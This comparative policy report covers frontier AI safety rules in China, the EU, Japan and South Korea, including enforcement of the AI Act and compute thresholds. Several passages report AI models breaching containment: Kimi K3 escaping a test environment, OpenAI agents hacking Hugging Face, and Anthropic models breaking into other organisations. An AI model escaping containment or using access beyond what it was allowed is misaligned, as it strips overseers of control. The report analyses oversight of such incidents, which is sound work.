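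Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophic ones. They recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk, as well as policies in which frontier developers state in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. This suggests that the existing assessment does not already cover catastrophic risk.

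In October 2025, the legislature added a clause on monitoring and assessing AI risks to the Cybersecurity Law, but the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the clause created no new legal requirements. The voluntary emergency response guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents into four levels of severity and advise companies on prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The newsletter found that they mention frontier risks only briefly, but they cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, so they would help in some serious incidents.

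In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that identified 11 threats. The report dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also included ways to limit an agent's autonomy and intervene in its work.

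Chinese regulators can also act quickly without a dedicated rule. Early in 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Like the US export control on Anthropic's system, the restriction was a response to one product and created no general duty.

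Most enforcement concerns matters other than catastrophic risk. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's increase in enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

### The safety association and company promises

China has no single counterpart to the British institute. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which brings together existing universities and research bodies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for governing frontier AI in China, but expects substantial difficulties at home. The association has mainly represented China in international discussions, and no law gives it access to models.

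Even that role may shrink, because Geopolitechs expected a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260's Framework 3.0 names the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation.

Company commitments cover some of what the law leaves out. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, at a session convened by CnAISDA, companies updated the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more signed. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model policy with "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can halt development or release. The policy sets thresholds for cyberattacks,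 biological threats and loss of control, which makes it much closer to a frontier safety rule than anything the government has issued.

Chinese AI developers have published little of their safety work. Three Chinese companies signed the commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, and Zhang and colleagues found that none had published the safety framework it promised. Five of the 17 signatories from other countries hadn't either. Only three of 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results.

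Companies did more on safety in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted a new safety department at ByteDance, steps to curb the use of Moonshot's Kimi model for cyber offence, and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model.

Publishing a model's weights weakens such precautions. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the British institute. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests, reported in May that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it said risk scores had risen severalfold.

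### National rules in preparation

By late 2026 China had still not issued a compulsory national rule requiring frontier models to be tested for catastrophic abilities. In August a vice-minister of industry put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That total does not show how many concern severe dangers. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described in July a state-led benchmark for model safety that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

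A general AI law may come later. In March the legislature's leaders promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, which AI Safety in China took to mean that no comprehensive law was imminent. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that this research was speeding up, and by October Chinese experts had drafted possible laws. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to control AI risks. He was worried at least partly that American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. In October Concordia AI concluded that China's new export controls on AI did not mean an end to open-weight releases.

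The most relevant proposal became public in early November. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg and others, describes broad standards for AI from development to use, prompted partly by fears that systems could escape human control. Officials gave no timetable. If the standards apply during development, then unlike the 2023 measures, they would cover models that companies haven't yet offered to the public.

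### Frontier oversight or content control

The main reason to see these documents as early steps towards frontier oversight is that Chinese guidance has led to binding rules before. TC260 often describes a problem in guidance, then writes a standard, and regulators make some of the standards compulsory. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. Regulators could also block a dangerous model without a new institution, by adding tests to the assessment they already run.

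Political attention has increased too. In July 2026 Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum* on the event identified the speech as his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

The same forum was cautious about what he meant. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The five-year plan calls for an "independent, controllable, and coordinated hardware–software ecosystem", which concerns dependence on foreign suppliers, not rogue AI. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

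The binding rules also suggest that China prioritises content. Labelling, which helps the authorities police information, was among the first parts of the framework's programme to become compulsory. In November 2026, officials presented an international standard that China had proposed with other countries on responding to deepfakes and model poisoning.

Some of the safety language clearly serves diplomacy. TC260 said its frameworks carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and published them in both Chinese and English. The committee releases each version during China's cybersecurity week in September, so it proves little that version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi met President Trump in Washington. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst said that Beijing had used earlier AI talks mainly to gather information about the United States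 and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches on safety seriously until China passes binding rules at least as strong as California's, which require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

Diplomacy doesn't explain everything, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to publish 90 pages on the failures of AI agents, or to warn its own companies that models can deceive their testers. Sheehan and Singer judge that the framework is mainly for domestic readers, and later evidence supports them. Chinese specialists, and some senior officials, probably do take catastrophic risk seriously. But specialists' concern has so far led to guidance rather than the kind of law that the Party's concern about information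 has produced. The clearest sign of a change would be a revised security assessment that a model could fail because of its capabilities, even if all its answers were politically acceptable.

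## The European Union: a growth plan beside a binding law

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can act against a model because of its dangerous abilities. China's binding rules do not yet allow this. The Act, which took effect in August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to look for catastrophic risks and reduce them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order such a model off the market. The EU's two main AI strategies, both from 2025, add very little to these rules, and someone who read only the strategies might conclude that Europe had hardly considered catastrophic risk.

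### Two plans for growth

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) starts from the premise that the "global race for leadership in AI is far from over". It lists 32 key actions on computing, data, adoption, skills and regulation, most of them with a target date. None concerns the risks of frontier models. The two regulatory actions are a help desk for companies with questions about the AI Act and a consultation on which parts of it they find difficult. The Commission described the Act as "imposing requirements only on high-risk AI applications", which leaves out the duties on frontier developers that were due to start that August.

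The computing targets were much more definite. The Commission had already selected 13 "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers with data and support for start-ups. It now wanted up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion investment facility to help pay for them. It also aimed to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission justified the gigafactories partly by arguing that the next frontier models should bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, but it did not discuss what might go wrong if they did.

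The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) followed in October, with about €1 billion to spread AI through sectors such as health care, robotics and manufacturing. It includes a Frontier AI Initiative to speed up European work on the most capable models. Covington (2025), a law firm, lists the initiative for the first quarter of 2026. Winners of EU-wide competitions would get free supercomputer time to build open frontier models. The strategy mentions frontier safety only in passing.

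| Passage | Definite elements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan: open the official call for gigafactories in late 2025 | body, action, date, money | 4 |
| Action plan: at least triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years | action, date | 2 |
| Apply AI: launch the Frontier AI Initiative | body, action, date, money | 4 |
| Apply AI: fund basic research, in particular on "safe and secure frontier AI" | body, action | 2 |
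| Apply AI: support for European frontier AI with safety as an integral feature "is needed" | none | 0 |

A year after the action plan, the EU had 19 AI Factories, while the gigafactories were still "coming soon", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

The action plan's lack of safety content is partly reasonable, because a plan doesn't need to repeat what the law already requires. But enforcing the law takes staff, and the plan could have committed the Commission to hiring them. The only new team it gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees frontier models, was for the help desk.

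France and Germany leave binding rules to the EU but have their own AI strategies, and only France has added much on catastrophic risk. In early 2025 it set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA links existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no legal power over developers. Germany's High-Tech Agenda of July 2025 aims for AI to account for a tenth of economic output by 2030, but it creates no comparable testing body and imposes no duties on frontier AI developers.

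### Which models the Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for models. "High-risk" systems are those with sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. "General-purpose AI models with systemic risk" are roughly the frontier models, and the Act covers them however customers use them.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The Commission can change the figure. South Korea has since set its own threshold.

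The six in the rule of thumb given earlier comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For the same example model, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The result is 3.6 times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, is about this size. A model trained on the same amount of text would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model would cross it on day 29 of a 104-day training run on the 10,000 chips in the earlier example. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips could reach the threshold in just under three days, so the Commission's computing plans would bring more European developers under the Act.

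The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total, so a strong model can fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, was among the strongest open models of its day. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. A developer whose model is above the threshold may also argue that it exceptionally poses no such risk.

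A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks will normally start before they reach the threshold. An independent panel of scientists can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a developer has failed to report a model. The duty scores the full 5 on the commitment test because it has a responsible party, a definite action, a deadline, legal force and an outside checker. The panel is an imperfect check, since it can't inspect a company's data centres.

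### What developers must do, and what the Commission can do to them

Once a model falls into the systemic-risk group, its developer has four further duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-team tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack.

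The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. The EU can fine a company for neglecting loss of control, whereas the 2025 US plan has no passage on it and China covers it mainly in guidance.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The table shows the powers that began in August 2026 and their public use by early December.

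| Power | Article | Public use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | several rounds of requests |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | none announced |
| Order safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | none announced |
| Impose fines | 101 | none announced |

A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it sets the maximum fine for the largest developers. The Commission can also turn safety promises that a company makes during an investigation into binding commitments. President Trump's Joint Commitment with six AI companies, by contrast, is only "morally binding".

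Under the Act, a developer assesses its own model and may release it without a licence or prior approval, whereas a Chinese provider must pass an assessment before launching a public chatbot. The Commission can intervene against a dangerous model, but it may have to do so after people have started using it, which is too late if the model's weights are already public.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

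Under the safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each. For each model, it then identifies the possible systemic risks, tests for them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards or not proceed. The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a model report, normally before release. It must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

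The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. An incident like the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day deadline.

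The weakest part of the chapter is the decision about acceptable risk. The developer sets the criteria, applies them to its own product and has a commercial interest in finding the risk acceptable. The AI Office can challenge weak criteria, but it needs staff who understand the model nearly as well as the people who built it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that it found the copyright and transparency rules harder to accept than those on catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

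### What the omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The part that amends the AI Act delayed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the package also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

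The omnibus gave some companies, such as European banks that use AI to score borrowers, sixteen more months to prepare. It left the frontier duties on companies such as OpenAI and Google in place, and did not delay them or the Commission's powers to enforce them.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office had few staff for its job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may describe overlapping groups. Each number is well below the more than 100 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. The AI Office can also draw on the scientific panel of 60 experts, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

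Enforcement began days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic said its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post was published.

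The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

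OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Under the voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States, officials could not have compelled the companies to provide more.

By late November, the European Commission had asked the two companies further questions, some suggested by the scientific panel. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter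 #115*.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases the first enforcement test of the rules. They are legally difficult because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the exemption covers them. The Commission has a fairly good answer, since the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from "development". Its position would be stronger if the escaped agents ran on models already on sale. But if the lawyers are right, a company could run its most powerful model privately for months outside the Act, as long as it called the work testing. That would be a serious gap, because loss of control may well happen before release.

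Commission President Ursula von der Leyen went further in September and called for pacing frontier AI models, Euronews reported in *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The Act lets the Commission restrict a particular model when it has serious grounds for concern, but gives it no general power to make all developers slow down or wait.

The think tank The Future Society and two other groups want the Commission to use its existing powers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify what companies declare about training compute and test results. Reliance on these declarations is the main weakness of the EU's compute oversight, because developers calculate their own training compute and an official without data-centre records or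 access to the model would struggle to dispute the figure.

### The competitiveness objection

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would stop Europe from competing. The Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* reported that the Commission had already shown it was open to amending the Act when it launched the action plan that April. The companies eventually got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems, but none for frontier models.

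That was a sensible place to draw the line. The high-risk rules reach thousands of ordinary businesses, and in the Apply AI Strategy the Commission acknowledged that uncertainty about the Act was slowing adoption. The systemic-risk duties apply to the few companies able to pay for enormous training runs. They cover American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe equally, so they don't directly favour foreign rivals. The action plan also points to larger obstacles. Europe has less data-centre capacity than the United States or China, and getting permission to build a data centre often takes more than 48 months.

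The objection still has some force. A fixed compliance cost burdens Mistral more than Google, and more European companies will have to pay it if the gigafactories succeed. Foreign developers can also keep their newest models out of Europe, leaving European firms with older tools, though few would readily give up such a large market.

Politics may make enforcement harder. McNeil noted that recent antitrust fines on American technology companies had irritated President Trump, and the first two companies under investigation are American. The Commission is also seeking a global agreement on AI that would need American support, which a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could make harder to win.

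## Japan and South Korea: a framework law with and without a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, and Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, are both framework laws. They create institutions, require the government to write a national AI plan, and leave most of the detail to later decrees or guidelines. South Korea uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Japan has no threshold, and its law places no compulsory duties on frontier developers.

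### What Japan's law lets the state do

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It requires the government to write guidelines on developing and using AI properly (Article 13), carry out research and studies on AI (Article 16) and draw up a Basic Plan (Article 18). In slides from July 2025, Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for science and technology policy, described an approach in which the state investigates and collects information, then offers companies and the public guidance, advice and information. Companies are expected to cooperate.

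The Act sets no penalties. If a developer ignored official advice, the government could publicise the problem or look for a power in another law. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of slides on strengthening the country's safety institute, Japan's Cabinet Office classified Japan's approach as "soft law", the EU's as hard law, China's as state control and that of the United States as non-regulation combined with export promotion.

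According to the same slides, the institute will support Article 16 investigations into matters such as deepfakes, intellectual property infringement and hiring discrimination. Officials could presumably also use the article to investigate a dangerous frontier model. They would not have to show that the model had passed any threshold, but the developer would decide how much to tell them.

### Two Basic Plans in seven months

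Japan's cabinet adopted the first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on 23 December 2025. The plan aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", because Japanese people used AI less, and Japanese companies invested less in it, than those elsewhere. The risks it listed included hallucinations, discrimination, crime, disinformation and cyberattacks, but not biological or chemical weapons or loss of control. Its firmest safety commitment was to "immediately expand staffing to approximately twice the current level" at the Japan AI Safety Institute, with Britain's institute of about 200 people as the benchmark.

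The plan was due for review every year, but the government started revising it after about six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that officials were concerned about cyberattacks involving models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The cabinet adopted *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) on 14 July 2026.

The second plan gives more attention to the gravest risks. It refers repeatedly to "highly capable frontier AI" and names autonomous cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions. The last is closest to loss of control, and the plan also calls for building control functions into the design of models. Unlike China's safety framework, however, its section on governance does not describe a system that escapes its operators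 or resists correction.

The institute also got more tasks. It is to evaluate frontier AI in order to deter threats to national security, assess how well models carry out cyberattacks, and share information in a crisis. The government promised a mechanism for using the results in ministries' rules and operations. The Wilson Center had found no public sign of such a mechanism in the United States. However, the second plan dropped the target of doubling the institute's staff and promised only to recruit more people.

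The Cabinet Office and other ministries will also "proactively and continuously review" the AI Promotion Act. The review could lead to compulsory rules, though the plan does not specify what officials might change. Both plans address the supply of compute, including data centres, chips and a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, but neither proposes that the government find out who is training large models.

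### What the Japanese institute can do

Japan set up its safety institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. By March 2026 the institute had published guides to AI evaluation and red-team testing, an open-source evaluation tool, a guidebook on responding to AI incidents and a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It had also joined other countries' institutes in testing exercises. This work is useful to companies checking their own chatbots, but it doesn't give ministers an assessment of whether a new frontier model is dangerous.

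In its April slides, the Cabinet Office said that Japan's AI Safety Institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and that it was not examining models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. It blamed a shortage of staff and money, which had left the institute producing guides for businesses. The economy ministry (METI) had reached much the same conclusion in January in its plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). Few governments describe their own safety institutes so bluntly, although both bodies were also arguing for more money.

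Japan's institute received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for the 2024 fiscal year and ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times as much, in the next one. At the exchange rate in the first Basic Plan, ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million, compared with an average of £60 million a year for the British institute. But supplementary budgets are one-off, and the ruling party's digital policy group had asked for stable annual grants instead. The ¥8.8 billion was about 2% of the ¥438 billion for AI in that supplementary budget. For the 2026 fiscal year, Japan's Cabinet Office lists ¥387.3 billion in *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* for a single programme to develop foundation models for robots and other physical AI.

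Hiring has been slower. The institute had 31 staff in the April slides, including people who also held posts elsewhere. That number had barely changed more than three months after the promise to double staffing "immediately". The slides' roadmap sets targets of 60 people in the fiscal year ending March 2027 and 100 by the 2028 fiscal year. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200. The roadmap also includes the deployment of artificial general intelligence, apparently within the same three years.

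Ministries were due to lend the institute 13 officials by about July 2026, but only three would work on AI security and national security. Five would work on data quality, certification, and guidelines for sectors such as health care and finance. The institute says that limits on civil servants' pay make it harder to recruit specialists. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" spread across bodies with different rules on handling information, which slows it down. Those differences could be a serious problem for work on unreleased models, since developers will want to know exactly who can see them.

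Access to those models depends on agreements. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share information about evaluations, develop tools to measure models' abilities and risks, and exchange views on future technology. The Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum includes no promise to give the institute models before release. The ruling party's group wanted developers around the world to commission such tests from the institute, and the roadmap includes evaluations of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. These tests would bring the institute much closer to its British counterpart, but in April 2026 it still had to build the facilities to run them.

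### South Korea's threshold and the duties attached to it

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes its three sets of rules: transparency for generative AI and high-impact systems, broader duties for high-impact AI in sensitive fields, and safety requirements for frontier models. The law gives little detail on whom each requirement covers, so its scope depends heavily on the implementing decree.

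To count as "high-performance AI" under the decree, a system must have used at least 10²⁶ operations in training. The science ministry chose that figure partly because of the American standard. President Biden's order had used the same number, but President Trump had already revoked the order. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the threshold in operations per second, but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) confirms that the ministry counts cumulative training compute.

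According to the International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, South Korea's conditions include the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, in addition to compute. These extra conditions appear to exempt some models above the compute threshold, whereas the EU's extra criteria let the Commission add models that fall below its threshold.

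A company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report what it has done to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that a draft notice also required companies to manage incidents and report within set times. These duties are similar to the EU's, though less detailed than its Code of Practice. The law can also apply to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. Some large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives officials someone to send orders to and partly addresses British ministers' argument that one country can do little about foreign developers.

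The penalties are small for a company that can afford a training run of this size. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the ministry first orders a company to correct a problem and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. The EU's maximum is several hundred times higher, even without counting fines based on a percentage of turnover. The ministry also will not investigate or penalise companies during a grace period of at least a year, which runs until 22 January 2027 or later if officials extend it.

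Korean officials described the safety duties as the first of their kind in the world. That could be true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk took effect more than five months earlier.

### How many models meet it

When the law took effect, the government believed that no AI model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Jie. This is plausible for Korean models but more surprising for American ones. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but 100,000 would need only 29, and American companies already had clusters of that size before the law took effect. The government may have been relying on the other two conditions, or on the fact that developers rarely publish their training compute. Either way, its belief that no model met all the criteria doesn't prove that none had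 passed 10²⁶ operations.

The count may also be out of date. Matt Clifford's plan for the British government said that frontier training compute was growing roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs in December 2026 would be about five times as large as those in January, so a developer at a fifth of the threshold when the law took effect could have reached it by now.

### A plan to join the top three

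In February 2026, South Korea's government published its AI action plan, which is also the law's official basic plan for 2026 to 2028. The National AI Strategy Committee had drafted it in about 100 meetings over three months, with eight subcommittees and six task forces. Its goal is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan mentions the American and Chinese action plans of July 2025 as background.

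The plan's twelve strategic fields include computing infrastructure (an "AI highway"), talent, AI models, industry, culture and defence. None has "safety" in its name. The closest is probably "AI regulatory innovation", a heading that scores 0 on the commitment test because it names no body or definite action. South Korea's firmest safety wording is in the decree, so the table includes the decree alongside the plans.

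| Passage | Definite elements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, December 2025: double the institute's staff "immediately" | body, action, time | 3 |
| Japan, July 2026: expand the institute's staff through recruitment | body, action | 2 |
| Japan, July 2026: keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act | body | 1 |
| South Korea, action plan: "AI regulatory innovation" | none | 0 |
| *South Korea, action plan: become one of the top three AI powers* | none | 0 |
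| South Korea, decree: manage and report the risks of high-performance AI | body, action, deadline, legal power | 4 |

Japan's first promise earns the point for timing because the April 2026 slides were enough to show that the government had missed it, and the point is meant for promises that can be checked in this way. A strict grader would give the promise a 2, since "immediately" is not a date. Japan's second plan scores lower than its first, even though it covers far more serious dangers.

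The Korean decree scores as high as President Biden's reporting duty, because the test takes no account of how many companies a duty covers.

### Forty-two models, all already released

South Korea's safety institute opened in November 2024 and has a basis in Article 12 of the AI Basic Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026, contents list). Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that the institute had evaluated 42 AI models. That is more than the 30 frontier models in the British government's progress report of January 2026, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of model or test.

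All 42 were already on the market. Money Today found that South Korea had no procedure for checking models before release, and that even the country's flagship models had not undergone such a check. The newspaper contrasted this with the United States, where the government offers a voluntary "stress test" before release, though the newspaper described it as mandatory for major developers. Testing after release can still help users choose between products or lead a developer to fix a flaw.

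The Japanese and Korean institutes have also worked with each other and with institutes elsewhere. In July 2026 the international network of safety institutes met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). On 8 and 9 October the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026). The Korean institute presented its model evaluations and its red-team tests of systems that handle images and sound as well as text. This was probably more useful to the Japanese institute than another guide, because it was only starting to build its own tests.

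### The case for a rule that covers nobody

Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argued that South Korea's draft decree was much weaker than many foreign observers had expected. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, criticised the rules in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), calling compute thresholds a blunt obligation and objecting to reporting that focuses on process rather than how AI systems perform.

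The two complaints are in tension, since a rule that covers nobody can hardly burden companies much. But both make the sound point that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. Voters and legislators may also be falsely reassured if they believe that the country already regulates frontier AI.

Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, defended the law as a starting point, telling reporters that it passed because "we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". There is a good practical argument for this approach. Legislatures are slow, and after an accident they may write rules in a hurry. South Korea already has the duties, the responsible ministry and the power to issue orders, so it could cover more models by changing a number in a decree.

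The South Korean government can also change the decree quickly. On 21 May 2026 the science ministry published draft amendments that were due to take effect two months later, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Those amendments were meant to promote the AI industry and dealt with matters such as public procurement and people who have trouble using AI, so they don't show that the ministry wants to use the same procedure for frontier safety.

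Growth in compute may bring models under the rule without any amendment. If compute grows sixfold a year, a developer whose largest training run just reaches the EU's threshold would reach South Korea's about fifteen months later. Developers would also know the duties in advance and could prepare for them, which is fairer than writing a rule around a particular company's model.

This argument is convincing only if the government uses the waiting time. The ministry could ask developers for their training compute, publish its reasons for deciding that a model is or isn't covered, and have the institute practise testing models before release. It has instead ruled out investigations during the grace period and concentrated on advice and education, so it is gaining little experience of checking what developers tell it. Even if it did use the time well, a fine of $20,300 would be too small to matter,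 and the threshold would miss efficient models unless officials gained the power to designate them.

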